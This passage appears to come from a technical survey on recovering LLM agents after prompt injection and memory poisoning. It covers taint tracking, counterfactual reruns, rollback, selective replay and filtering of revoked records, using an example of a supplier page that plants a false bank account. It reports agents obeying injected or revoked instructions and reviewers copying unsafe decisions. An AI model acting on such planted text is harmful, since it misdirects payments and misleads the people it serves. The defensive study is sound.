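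Xu and colleagues then calibrate the cut-off for clearing an input. They take one known true flow from each of n groups of related software projects and sort the flows by score. For an acceptable miss rate α, the cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 1,000 groups and a miss rate of 1%, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. A true flow from a new project then has at most a 1% chance of scoring below the cut-off, if the new project comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

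In tests on four models, Sightline missed about 1% of true flows and cleared 44% to 66% of the inputs that had not reached the output. But only 12% to 14% of all inputs were unused, so this removed fewer than one label in ten. Agents that carry dozens of old messages may benefit more. In a smaller test on attacked agents, with the acceptable miss rate set at 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels. None of the 34 tool calls that carried out an attack got past a policy that blocked untrusted labels.

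An attacker has no reason to write text that resembles the calibration data. Xu and colleagues construct a case in which an attention head barely attends to an input, yet a different input would reverse the output. None of the 11,746 true flows they checked in one model looked like this, but none of those inputs was designed to evade detection. The risk of a miss also grows with each model call. If each call has an independent 1% chance of a miss, a chain of five calls has about a 5% chance of at least one, and the recall won't reach anything after the first miss.

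In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a different approach called permissive label propagation. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the system identifies which messages influenced a response, generates the response again from those messages alone, and labels the new version based on them. Since the excluded text isn't in the second context, it can affect the new response only through the choice of which messages to keep. That is a stronger basis for clearing a write than an estimate made afterwards. For W3, the system could have made the booking from the user's request alone, and the booking would never have carried the page's taint. But the system has to do this before the write, so the method cannot clear a booking that the assistant made with the page in its context.

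### Running the step again without the page

The most direct test of whether a write derives from a source is to remove the source and run the agent again. *CausalArmor* (2026), another defence against injection, uses a version of this test called leave-one-out, which measures how removing one passage changes the probabilities of the model's outputs.

A single rerun can mislead because the model may give a different answer by chance. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make their output repeatable. Suppose the assistant books the room in 70% of runs, whether or not it has seen the page. One rerun without the page then has a 30% chance of producing no booking, which would make W3 look derived from the page. The operator therefore needs repeated runs both with and without the page. Even with 20 of each, the standard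 error of the difference is about 14 percentage points, so a modest influence could easily go unnoticed.

Shah therefore compares distributions of outcomes and reports confidence intervals. Rerunning an early step also reruns every later one, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. To avoid this, Shah blames the latest step at which making the decision again still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. The method found the right step in artificial examples with known causes, but Shah did not validate it on real incidents.

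Duplicates can hide a real influence. By the time the assistant writes the email (W7), the false number may be in both the page and the saved note (W2), so removing only the page changes nothing. When Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of an input, the leave-one-out test's ranking score fell to between 54% and 69%, not far above chance. The operator should remove the page and everything already known to derive from it.

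The rerun also has to start from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model to rule out variation from the model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. Once the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same throughout, so checking only the grade would have missed the problem.

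Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend first rerunning the agent with nothing removed and measuring how often the reruns match the original run. They also warn against correcting an agent's history while leaving the error's effects in its environment. If the operator removes the page but leaves the false number in the purchasing database, the assistant may find it there. The rerun should begin from the state before the assistant opened the page and use simulated tools so that no second payment goes out.

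Replacing the page with a clean copy makes a fairer comparison than deleting it. If the page also listed the supplier's genuine prices, deleting it would change every write that used them, and those writes would also look derived from the injected text.

With these precautions, reruns are better at confirming an influence than at ruling one out. If the false number appears in 20 of 20 runs with the page and in none without it, the operator can be confident that the page caused it. But if a summary varies from run to run anyway, similar results with and without the page are only weak evidence that the page had no influence.

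### Choosing which mistake to risk

Benchmarks can be misleading about how much sound work a recall will destroy, because half of TaintBench's scenarios contain a real flow. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 writes in a company's log are derived. At NeuroTaint's overall error rates, the operator would find about 19 of the 20 but would also mark about 78 sound writes, so four in five marks would be wrong. If few of the sound writes were about the same topic as the page, the false alarms might fall to about five. Either way, one derived write would probably remain as residue.

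F1 treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but their costs can be very different. Let p be the probability that a write is derived, C the cost of reversing it if it is sound, and L the cost of leaving it if it is derived. Reversing it is the cheaper choice on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose that querying a sound payment wastes €100 of staff time, and missing a misdirected one loses €4,200. The company should query any payment with more than a 2.3% chance of being derived from the contaminated text. For a room booking, the costs might be €200 if a real meeting loses its room and €20 if an unwanted booking stays. The company should cancel only if it is more than 91% sure that the booking was derived from the contaminated text.

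These thresholds need probabilities, which the methods don't directly supply. NeuroTaint's confidence is a model's rating of its own answer, GIF's bits measure sensitivity, and Sightline's 1% is an average over many calls. An operator can still rank writes by score and then check by hand how often each range of scores is right.

L should also include any harm agents may later cause by using a write that stays in place. By that measure, the weekly summary (W4) could be one of the most harmful writes to miss. It moved no money itself, but any assistant that retrieves it may repeat the claim about the supplier's new account. The summary also contains four true facts, so C is not zero. Its threshold depends on whether the operator can remove the false claim without losing the rest.

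## Withdrawing contaminated memory and rebuilding what was sound

Deleting the weekly summary, W4, removes its four true facts along with the false claim. If the system can rewrite the summary from clean notes, it can restore those facts with roughly one model call, so the operator can justify removing W4 on much weaker evidence.

### Deleting, wiping, rolling back or replaying

An operator who knows the contaminated source can repair an agent's memory in four main ways. The operator can delete the record that came straight from the source, here the memory note W2, or wipe the whole memory. The other two options are to roll the memory back to a version from before the assistant read the page, or to withdraw everything derived from the page and replay only the steps that wrote the withdrawn material.

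| Response | W1, sound earlier note | W2, false account number | W4, one false claim and four true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete W2 | Stays | Gone | Stays, false claim included |
| Wipe memory | Lost | Gone | Lost |
| Roll back to before the page | Stays | Gone | Lost, with every other later note |
| Withdraw and replay | Stays | Withdrawn | Rebuilt without the false claim |

Deletion works if the agent hasn't yet made anything from the bad record. *MemPoison* (2026) deleted the poisoned record from a memory store, then repeated the search and the answer, and more than 90% of the poisoned answers became clean. Deleting W2 before the assistant wrote W4 would probably have worked just as well. The opportunity may be short, because an agent that saves a decision based on a revoked record stores that decision as an ordinary, current record (*Revoked but Still Authoritative*, 2026).

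Results are much worse once the error has spread. The benchmark in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* has 150 cases in which a faulty memory had already changed the agent's answer and had at least one other downstream effect. Deleting the memories the agent had retrieved corrected the answer in 34% of cases, but the agent got 43% of those wrong again when asked the same question in a fresh session with the repaired memory. Wiping all memory corrected 41% of the answers but also destroyed the sound memories. In a further 50 cases, most with several poisoned memories, wiping corrected only 6%, presumably because the task required what the agent had learned.

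An operator can also ask the agent to clean up its own memory, which requires no provenance graph. *MemSecBench* tested this on poisoned memories with a neutral request that didn't identify the bad content. On average, the agents removed the poison in 86% of cases but kept every required sound memory in only 62.5%. They did both in 56% of cases on average, with rates from 21% to 93% across the benchmark's 24 set-ups. An operator who checks only that the false number is gone would miss the more common failure, the loss of sound memories.

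In *memorywire*, deletion by source removed every kind of planted entry except instructions inside otherwise legitimate records from trusted sources. No automatic procedure that spared the rest of the store removed any of these, and the recovery tool sets them aside for a person to review. W4 also mixes true and false content, but the log records which notes went into it, so the system can write it again instead of trying to edit out the false part.

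### Returning the whole memory to an earlier version

Rollback is quick and simple when the agent has done little since the attack. In ten trials of *ElephantAgent*, a language model examined the recorded history and identified the step where injected text had entered, and the system restored the latest saved state from before that step. All ten recoveries succeeded, and the recovery command took a median of 1.8 seconds. The command also closed the old history so that nobody could load the contaminated state again.

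Rollback needs an earlier version and a way to make it current again. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which a memory store held an object's location and an erroneous update then changed it. A later message reported the error without repeating the original location. The system recovered the right location every time if it had kept earlier versions, and never if it had not. Graphiti, a memory system that marks superseded facts as invalid, still held the right location in every store but recovered none of them, because it has no operation that makes an invalid fact current again. W2 was a new note, so it has no earlier version. If the assistant had instead overwritten a note with the supplier's real account number in it, the operator would need both the old text and a way to reactivate it.

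*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the agent's entire memory at every write. A rollback loads one snapshot, makes it the version the agent reads from, and removes all the later ones. Because the notes are restored together, they agree with one another, which isn't guaranteed when an operator reverts them one by one. But the system has a single line of history and can't merge later notes into a restored version, so sound work is lost too. The office assistant would lose everything it had saved in the days after it read the page. The operator should copy the history before a rollback, in case the chosen version turns out to be too early.

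The system also accepts plain-language requests, such as to undo a particular update. It searches short descriptions of what changed in each version and picks the best match. In tests by Su and colleagues, it picked the right version 20.5% of the time on one benchmark and 33.4% on another (39.4% in a second passage of the paper). An operator with a log is therefore better off choosing the version by its identifier. Even so, rollback worked far better than leaving the memory alone and telling the model to answer as if the later updates had never happened. On the first benchmark, that instruction produced answer scores of 1% to 3%, depending on the model, compared with 31% to 39% after a rollback.

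### Selective replay

Uyar's selective replay keeps more of the later work by repeating only the steps that wrote contaminated memory. It works as follows:

1. Start from the suspicious sources and follow the parent links in the log to every saved note or summary derived from them.
2. Revoke all of those that are still active, so that later sessions cannot use them.
3. For each step that wrote a revoked item, remove the revoked inputs or replace them with versions that replay has already rebuilt.
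4. If the cleaned inputs are sufficient, run that writing step again and save the result.
5. If they are not, return to an earlier checkpoint and replay everything that came after it.

Step 4 saves work by rewriting a note without repeating the searches, file reads and conversation that led to it. Step 5 is the fallback for cases where the attack changed what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Suppose the poisoned text made the agent open a file it would otherwise have left alone. The log contains the file's contents as a genuine tool result, but a clean run would not have produced that result, so the system can't simply use it to rewrite the note.

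Uyar proves that the memory available to future sessions is independent of the revoked sources under four assumptions:

- **Explicit influence.** Everything that carries over from one session to another passes through saved, logged items.
- **Complete provenance.** The log records every parent of those items.
- **Sufficient starting set.** The suspicious sources include all the ones that were really compromised, and may include others.
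- **Deterministic replay.** A writing step gives the same output whenever it receives the same clean inputs.

The proof is that any saved item the sources could have influenced lies on a path of links from them, so revocation removes it. The replayed steps then receive only clean inputs, and what they save depends only on those inputs.

Explicit influence is easy to violate. An open conversation still has the page in its context, so the assistant could save the false number again after the repair. The operator needs to copy that conversation and then end it. People can also reintroduce the number, such as by typing it into a later request, which replay would use as clean material.

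Language models also don't reliably meet the determinism assumption. If the other three assumptions hold, a rerun still uses only clean inputs, so variation between runs doesn't by itself bring back the attacker's text. But the rewritten note may omit or alter a fact that the original had right, so someone should compare the two.

Uyar tested the method in 192 runs, covering eight task chains, two kinds of memory, two styles of attack and six responses. Each chain had four sessions. The agent encountered the attack in the first and gathered sound information in the second. The system then attempted the repair. The third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth required something the agent should have remembered. Uyar used a deterministic program with simple rules instead of a live language model to make the runs repeatable.

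The stealthy attacks rarely lasted into the third session even without repair, so only the explicit attacks give a useful comparison. The table gives the attack's success rate in the third session, the share of correct answers in the fourth, and the number of model calls made after detection. "Separate notes" means the agent retrieves individual entries from memory, and "rolling summary" means it keeps updating a single summary. The first two measures were the same for both kinds of memory.

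| Response | Attack success | Retention | Calls, separate notes | Calls, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the source | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wipe memory | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke without replay | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Roll back and replay everything later | 0 | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | 0 | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

Selective replay removed the attack and retained as much as rollback, with 9 calls instead of 17. The agent made 8 calls after detection even with no repair, so the repair itself took 1 call with selective replay and 9 with rollback. Revoking the notes without replaying anything retained nothing, so all the benefit over deletion came from rebuilding. Rollback retained as much as it did only because Uyar's version replays the later steps. A plain rollback like ChronoMem's would have discarded whatever the agent learned in the second session.

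Selective replay saved nothing on rolling summaries, where it fell back to rollback every time. The likely reason is that each version of the summary is written from the one before, so once the poisoned text gets in, every later version derives from it. *Forgetting Without Restarting* gives a general limit for state of this kind. If a session has T steps and the unwanted text enters at step τ, an exact repair has to recompute

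T − τ + 1

steps in the worst case, unless the system can show which later steps made no use of the text. In a session of 100 steps, a source that entered at step 91 requires 10 steps of replay, while one that entered at step 5 requires 96, hardly fewer than starting again. In the paper's own tests, replay from the point of entry recomputed up to nine times fewer tokens than a full restart. Separate notes do better because a writing step reads only a few of them, and the log can show that a contaminated note wasn't among them.

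The live test was much smaller. Uyar also tried selective replay three times in each of the two scenarios where the attack had persisted in every unrepaired run. The tests used Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, with separate notes and explicit attacks. The attack failed in all six runs, and the agent answered correctly in both the third and fourth sessions. For the reimbursement note, the system revoked four items and replayed two writing steps. The agent went back to the public travel policy and still remembered that contractors could claim $45 a day for meals.

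Those six runs show that the method can work with a real model, but not how often it would. Uyar chose the two scenarios because they were the strongest, and live runs with rolling summaries were unstable. The system also started with the contaminated source already identified, usually a single malicious file read, so neither test includes the errors an operator might make in finding it.

### Withdraw first and republish last

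A source that an agent has used for months may have hundreds of descendants, and rebuilding them all could take a lot of work. MemoRepair, by Zhao and colleagues, addresses this for deletions, corrections and changes to a tool's interface (migrations).

MemoRepair starts by withdrawing the source and everything reachable from it. Skipping this step cut the repair time by about half in one test, but every affected item then stayed in service throughout the repair. Next, the system looks for a way to rebuild each derived item, such as recomputing a cached result or asking a model to regenerate a summary from the remaining notes. Items with no workable method stay withdrawn.

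The system then chooses which of the other items are worth rebuilding and rebuilds each one after the items it depends on. It republishes a new version only if that version and every rebuilt item it relies on pass a set of checks. Otherwise, the new version stays out of service.

The choice of what to rebuild is an optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if the system rebuilds item i and 0 if it does not. If wᵢ is the item's value, cᵢ its cost, and λ the weight given to cost, the system maximises

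Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ.

It can select only items it can rebuild. It must also satisfy xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever item i needs item j, so it cannot select an item without its prerequisites.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and there are three candidates.

| Item | Value | Cost | Needs | Value − 0.5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | Nothing | −1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | A | 3 |
| C | 1 | 6 | Nothing | −2 |

B would score 3 alone, but the system can't have B without A. A and B together score 2, all three items score 0, and so does doing nothing, so the best choice is A and B. If the system decided on each item separately, it would reject A and lose B as well.

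Trying every combination is easy with three items, but 100 items have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Zhao and colleagues avoid trying them all by converting the problem into a minimum cut, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The minimum cut can be pictured using a network of pipes between an inlet and an outlet. Each item with a positive score has a pipe from the inlet, each item with a negative score has a pipe to the outlet, and the pipe's capacity is the size of the score. An unbreakable pipe runs from each item to anything it needs.

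The task is to separate the inlet from the outlet by cutting pipes with the least total capacity. Here, water can flow from the inlet to B (capacity 3), from B to A, and from A to the outlet (capacity 1). The last pipe has the least capacity, and cutting it leaves A and B connected to the inlet, so the system rebuilds both. Their total score is 3 − 1 = 2. C has no connection to the inlet, so the system leaves it out. This method works for a fixed λ, but a strict limit on total rebuilding work would make this a form of the knapsack problem, which is much harder in general.

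Zhao and colleagues tested the system with λ = 0.3 on ToolBench, a collection of tool-use records, and MemoryArena, a set of long task histories. The next table shows what share of the derived items with a possible repair method the system rebuilt and republished. The "maximum" column is the share that passed the checks when the system attempted every executable repair, and the cost is relative to attempting them all.

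| Benchmark | Event | MemoRepair | Maximum | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench | Correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench | Migration | 36.5% | 38.7% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena | Deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena | Correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena | Migration | 17.0% | 18.4% | 0.64 |

The selection recovered 91% to 94% of what was possible with 57% to 76% of the effort. A greedy rule that ranked items by value per unit of effort recovered less in every case. The paper also reports exposure, the share of affected items still in service after the repair. It was 70% to 94% for six existing memory systems without this kind of repair and zero for MemoRepair.

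That zero follows from assuming that the provenance graph is complete, because withdrawing everything reachable from the source then leaves nothing affected in service, whatever happens next. Withdrawing everything and rebuilding nothing also scored zero. The score rises above zero when even a small share of the graph's arrows is missing.

The low figures for deletion in MemoryArena matter more for a recall, because an operator who finds an injected page will often have nothing to replace it with and can only delete it. Even with no limit on resources, MemoRepair could rebuild only 5.5% of the items after a deletion, because most derived records and final answers needed the deleted source as an input. With a verified replacement, the operator can treat the injection as a correction instead, and MemoRepair rebuilt 33% of the items after corrections on the same benchmark. It is therefore worth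 asking the supplier for the correct page or account details before giving up on the dependent items.

How much rebuilding helps the agent's work is hard to judge from these tests. Zhao and colleagues calculate their task score from which items are missing or out of date instead of running the tasks and grading the results. On ToolBench deletions, MemoRepair scored 1.60 points below an unaffected memory, and withdrawal alone scored 1.96 points below. If rebuilding would take days, an operator could reasonably withdraw everything now and rebuild items only when someone needs them.

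A recall also needs extra checks before an item is republished. In the experiment, checking only an item's format wrongly passed 89% of bad versions, running only task tests passed 30%, and the full set of checks passed none. But these checks only test whether an item works with current sources and tools, and an attacker's instruction can pass them. For W4, the operator should also check that the new summary doesn't mention the changed account, in digits or in words.

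Some agents learn skills by training a model on their experience, and no memory search can find the influence of contaminated memory on that model. In a test on a trained tool-use skill, withdrawing and repairing the stored items raised the model's suppression of the unwanted material only from 9% to 12.5%. Adding a method that adjusts the model's weights raised it to 86%. If the company has trained a model on the assistant's notes since the attack, the operator should count that model as a derived item too.

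### When clean evidence also supports an item

A derived item can be right for reasons unrelated to the contaminated source. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* therefore keeps an affected item if it can trace the item to at least one independent, trusted source. This avoids a lot of rebuilding. In the 150 cases, 141 of the 143 derived memories passed this test, and the system quarantined none.

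The test is too lenient for W4. It requires only one clean source, however little of the item that source supports. The paper gives the example of a plan that sets both a destination and a budget, which the system would keep even if the clean source supported only the destination. Clean notes support four of W4's five claims, so the system would probably keep the whole summary, including the false claim. After an injection, an operator should apply the test to each claim separately.

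The same method saves money by replaying only the affected steps that lead to the failed answer. It corrected that answer in 85% of cases, with an average of 5.7 model calls. But in 27% of the corrected cases, the error returned when the researchers asked the question again with the repaired memory. Replaying nearly all the steps cut this to 7% but took 24 calls per case. Most of the difference probably comes from stale facts, which recurred 78% of the time. In the 50 additional cases, all with poisoned memories, only 6% of the errors returned.

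A correct answer immediately after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the memory is clean. A better test is to ask the question again in a new session that has only the repaired memory. For the office assistant, that could mean asking for the supplier's account details and for help preparing an invoice.

### Marking items and checking them at use

*MAP-Graph* postpones much of the work until an agent tries to use an item. When someone revokes a source, the system immediately updates the records that cite it directly and any that already list it as a suspect ancestor. It finds the remaining descendants by tracing their ancestry when an agent next considers them. It marks these descendants and keeps them in the store as evidence.

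The system multiplies an item's relevance to a search by a trust score, and cuts that score by 85% if any of the item's ancestors has been revoked. Before an agent acts, a second check examines the memories behind the decision. It blocks any high-risk action that relies on an item with a suspect ancestor. For other actions, it may block the action, remove the suspect material or require fresh verification.

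In a test on 2,700 synthetic tasks, with a check before each action, no action that relied on poisoned memory went ahead in the 450 tasks designed for that attack, and none did in the 450 with a revoked source. Without the check, about 35% of each group went through. The check was less reliable in another 450 tasks that tested whether it could judge an action's risk, allowing 41 actions it should have stopped. The test simulated all actions and cleared the memory between tasks, so it doesn't cover a note that survives for weeks.

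If the operator revoked the supplier's page, the system would mark W2 at once but might not mark W4 until an agent next retrieved it. Checking at retrieval also catches items that agents write after the recall begins, which a single search at the start would miss, provided the log records their parents. But the check protects only readers that use it. A reporting program that reads the memory database directly would still find the false claim in W4. The system also rebuilds nothing, so the four true facts would remain under suspicion because of the fifth.

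### Repairing W2 and W4

The office assistant needs parts of several of these methods. The operator should withdraw W2 and W4 together before rebuilding either, and end the conversation in which the assistant read the page. If W2 were still available while the system rewrote the summary, the assistant could retrieve W2 and put the false number back in.

W2 contains only the false number, so there is nothing worth rebuilding. It should stay withdrawn, with a copy in the evidence log. If someone at the company calls the supplier using a phone number from an old contract and confirms the right account, the assistant can save the account in a new note with the call as its source.

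The system can rebuild W4 from its other parents, the notes behind the four true facts, because the log shows that none of them derives from the page. It runs the summarising step again with only those notes. The operator then checks that all four facts are present and accurate, that nothing refers to a change of account, and that the new version lists only clean parents. If it still listed W2, it would be withdrawn again in the next search.

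Treating W2 as a required input could prevent this, because MemoRepair won't rebuild an item if its repair method requires another affected item that can't be repaired. W4 would then stay withdrawn for as long as W2 did, so the operator should specify that the summary can do without W2. In the selection problem, W4 may also be worth rebuilding for the sake of later work. If a monthly report draws on W4, then W4 corresponds to A and the report to B.

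The repair would take more work if the assistant kept one rolling summary instead of writing a new one each week. The operator would have to go back to the last version before the page and replay every update since, even those about other suppliers. Separate weekly summaries limit the replay to W4 and whatever the agents have since made from it.

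## Copies and summaries that keep acting after deletion

Withdrawing W2 and rebuilding W4 deals with the two memory items in the provenance graph. But copies that the agents' software made for its own use may still contain the false account number, or just the claim that the supplier has changed its bank details.

| Place | What the supplier's page might have left there | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|
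| Embeddings, the lists of numbers that let a memory system search notes by meaning | A search entry computed from W2 | Delete the entry or compute it again from clean text |
| Caches, which hold earlier results for reuse | A ready-made answer to "Where do we pay this supplier?" | Clear every answer that used a withdrawn item |
| Summaries | A paraphrase without the digits | Rebuild them from clean inputs |
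| Learned skills | A saved procedure for paying invoices that includes the false number | Withdraw the procedure and write it again |
| Other agents' stores | A copy of W2, or a conclusion based on it | Trace and withdraw items there too |
| Trained weights | A tendency to repeat the false number | Return to an earlier model or retrain without the tainted notes |

A stored item can have no effect for a while, then influence an agent again when the agent retrieves it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, point out that this makes a recovery harder to prove than an attack. One successful run shows that an attack works, but proving a recovery requires covering every place from which the influence could return. Their survey of 683 papers found little evidence on repairing derived items, or on whether a repaired agent stays clean once it starts learning again.

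### Revoked records that agents still read

Many memory systems respond to a change by keeping the old record and marking it invalid. This is called soft revocation, and it suits a recall because the operator needs W2 as evidence. But it works only if the mark stops agents from reading the record.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative*, a September 2026 study, tested this on five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. The researchers gave each system an old policy and its replacement. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. An agent then searched the memory with an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. It saw the text of the records but not their dates or revocation marks, which is how applications normally pass memories to a model. The study ran each scenario ten times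 with each of nine models from six vendors.

The systems failed in three ways. When cognee, langmem and mem0 had to infer from ordinary text that one policy had replaced another, they stored both policies and never recorded the revocation. Zep recorded the revocation in six of the nine scenarios but didn't expose it to the application, so the application couldn't filter on it. Graphiti exposed the revocation but still returned the revoked record, as did mem0 when the researchers switched off its standard filter.

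The paper's summary that no system enforces revocation by default slightly understates what mem0 does. When the researchers wrote the expiry mark themselves, mem0's standard filter withheld every revoked record. Cognee and langmem also returned no revoked records in that condition, because they had deleted the old policies outright.

The remaining two set-ups, Graphiti and mem0 without its filter, returned both policies. In every scenario they ranked the revoked policy above its replacement, and agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 runs. The researchers attribute the ranking to the old policies' more absolute wording, which similarity search tends to favour, and an attacker can use such wording too.

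| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Tell the model to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Check the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Remove revoked records from the search results | 0% |

Telling the model to disregard outdated facts did little because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. The check on the chosen action worked better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which a real application might not have available.

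The 43.1% is an average over very different cases. The rate was 15% for the most resistant model and 60% for the least, and more capable models were not consistently safer. It ranged from zero to 94% across scenarios. In the scenario closest to a prompt injection, the revoked record was a direct instruction to grant access, and agents obeyed it in 64% of runs.

An operator can find out which kind of system the company has by marking W2 as revoked and then searching for the supplier's account the way the agents do. If the search returns W2 with its mark, the application can filter it out. If it returns W2 without the mark, it is safer to move W2 to the evidence log and delete it from the live store.

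### Checking records as the agent reads them

The researchers also developed a guard that sits between the agent and its memory and checks each record when the agent reads it. The guard first withholds any record the memory system has marked as revoked. It then compares the remaining records in pairs and, if two conflict, withholds the older one. It deletes nothing and reports each withheld record to the application with a reason.

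Two records conflict if they are about the same subject and disagree. To test for the same subject, the guard reduces each text to its main words and calculates

overlap = words in common / words in the shorter text.

The overlap must be at least 0.45. The records count as disagreeing if they contain opposite terms, use different amounts of negation, or both contain numbers but share none. If the guard can't determine which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version used the search ranking to break ties. On one system, this hid the current policy, kept the revoked one, and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

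The guard's rule of hiding the older of two conflicting notes is dangerous after an injection. Suppose an older, genuine note says "supplier account number 1111" and W2 says "supplier new account number 2222". They share three of the shorter note's four words, an overlap of 0.75, and have no number in common, so the guard would hide the genuine note and pass the false one to the agent. The study assumed that the newest policy was the right one, but an attacker's text is often the newest record in the store. The operator should mark W2 as revoked before relying on the guard. Saving the verified account number in a new note also helps, because W2 is then the older note.

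Where the memory system exposed its revocation marks, the guard and a simple filter that read the same marks both prevented every unsafe action. The guard's comparison of pairs is more useful when the marks are missing. On mem0 without marks, the guard reduced unsafe actions to zero in both configurations, compared with 5 and 24 out of 810 with the filter. On Zep, agents still took 315 unsafe actions with the guard, compared with 364 without it, partly because Zep splits one policy across several records and revokes only some of them. Across all the tests where systems had to detect the change from ordinary text, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records. For a recall, the guard is therefore a useful second layer behind explicit marks, but a poor replacement for them.

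### Decisions saved from a revoked record

The filter's perfect score came from tests in which agents only read from memory. In another test on Graphiti, agents that had acted on the revoked policy also saved their decisions, and new agents handled later, related tasks with the filter on. When the researchers stored each decision as an explicit record, the new agents took the unsafe action in 72% of runs on the first of these tasks and 83% on the third. The filter had removed the old policy but not the saved decisions, which were current and unmarked.

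Graphiti's normal process for taking in text limited the damage. It kept only 22 of 358 such decisions as current records. With the filter on, the unsafe rate was 7.5% on the first later task and 12.8% on the third. A company whose agents deliberately log their decisions should expect something closer to the higher figures. The log of parents connects such a decision to the page, so the operator can withdraw it along with W2.

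Review by a second agent is a weak safeguard if that agent reads the same store. The researchers gave a reviewing agent its own, independently worded question and didn't show it the first agent's answer. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action and saved its decision, the reviewer made the same choice in 341 of 354 runs. Even when the first agent saved nothing, the reviewer agreed in 82% of the bad cases. Filtering revoked records out of every agent's searches reduced the unsafe actions to zero, so the company needs the filter on every agent that can read the store, including reviewers.

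### Deleting the original but not the summary

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured what remains when a system deletes an original record but not the summaries made from it. They hid random codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in users' past conversations with an agent. The memory system stored each conversation as the original messages, a list of key facts or a one-sentence summary. After a deletion, they tried to extract the codes by asking the agent for them directly, asking what it remembered about the user, and posing as a developer who wanted a memory dump.

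The forgetting residue score is the share of codes that the agent still reveals, calculated separately for original records and summaries. The reported score is the higher of the two.

| Model | What the memory stores | No deletion | Original deleted | Summary repaired too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Original messages | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Key facts | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | One sentence | 19% | 19% | 0% |
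| GPT-4o-mini | Original messages | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Key facts | 20% | 22% | 0% |

Once the memory contained summaries, deleting the original had no measurable effect. Repairing the summaries brought the score to zero, whether by rewriting them from cleaned messages, removing the affected text, or replacing the code with a redaction mark.

The residue of about 20% is low only because most summaries had already dropped the code. A false claim in ordinary words, such as the paraphrase in W4, would probably survive more often. In a related test on Gemma, replacing original messages with one-sentence summaries cut recall of exact strings from about 40% to 32%, while recall of facts that could be paraphrased stayed at about 43% to 44%.

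The deletion test was also small, with 50 conversation histories. It counted only exact copies of the codes, and Chen and colleagues did not look for residue in embeddings or caches. The zeros in the last column therefore show that the agent stopped repeating the codes, but they don't rule out other traces of the conversation.

### Summaries that pass a filter and still change behaviour

A summary can also influence an agent even when no sentence in it looks harmful. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of simulated online discussions. Within each pair, they changed only one agent's instructions, telling it to be hostile in one version and constructive in the other. The later agents had neutral instructions and worked from a running summary and the message they were answering. An automatic classifier scored each text's toxicity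 from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxic.

Every summary passed the filter. Those from the hostile discussions averaged 0.085, far below the threshold, because the summaries had dropped the insults and kept only the sense of a heated dispute. Yet the replies that followed averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive versions. The researchers call the difference the sub-threshold propagation gap:

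gap = average toxicity of replies after a hostile start − average toxicity of replies after a constructive start,

counting only replies written from summaries that passed the filter. Here the gap is 0.141 − 0.001 = 0.140.

The summary did not cause all of that gap, because the later agents could also read the message they were answering. When they had only the summary, the gap was 0.097. The effect also depended heavily on the model. These figures are for GPT-4o-mini, and with Llama 3.1 8B the gap was only 0.015 even when the later agents saw both the summary and the message.

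The most useful result for a recall is that cleaning worked better before summarising than after. Redacting the hostile messages before anything summarised them reduced the gap to 0.0004, while rewriting the finished summary left a gap of 0.086. Part of that improvement probably came from cleaning the messages that later agents read directly. The experiment was also about tone, and the results might differ for a false account number. Even so, the result supports rebuilding W4 from clean notes, since an editor who deletes one sentence could easily leave wording that hints at a change of account.

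### Corrections in conversation and automatic clean-up

Telling the assistant that the account number is wrong does not remove W2. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that corrections made in conversation did not last while the poisoned record remained available for retrieval. The assistant may accept the correction and then use the false number again the next time a search returns W2. A user who has corrected the assistant should therefore also report the problem, so that someone can withdraw the record.

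Automatic clean-up can remove the record. The test in *memorywire*, where deletion by source scored 0.64 and content detectors 0.036, rated clean-up procedures by recovery completeness:

RC = [2ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR.

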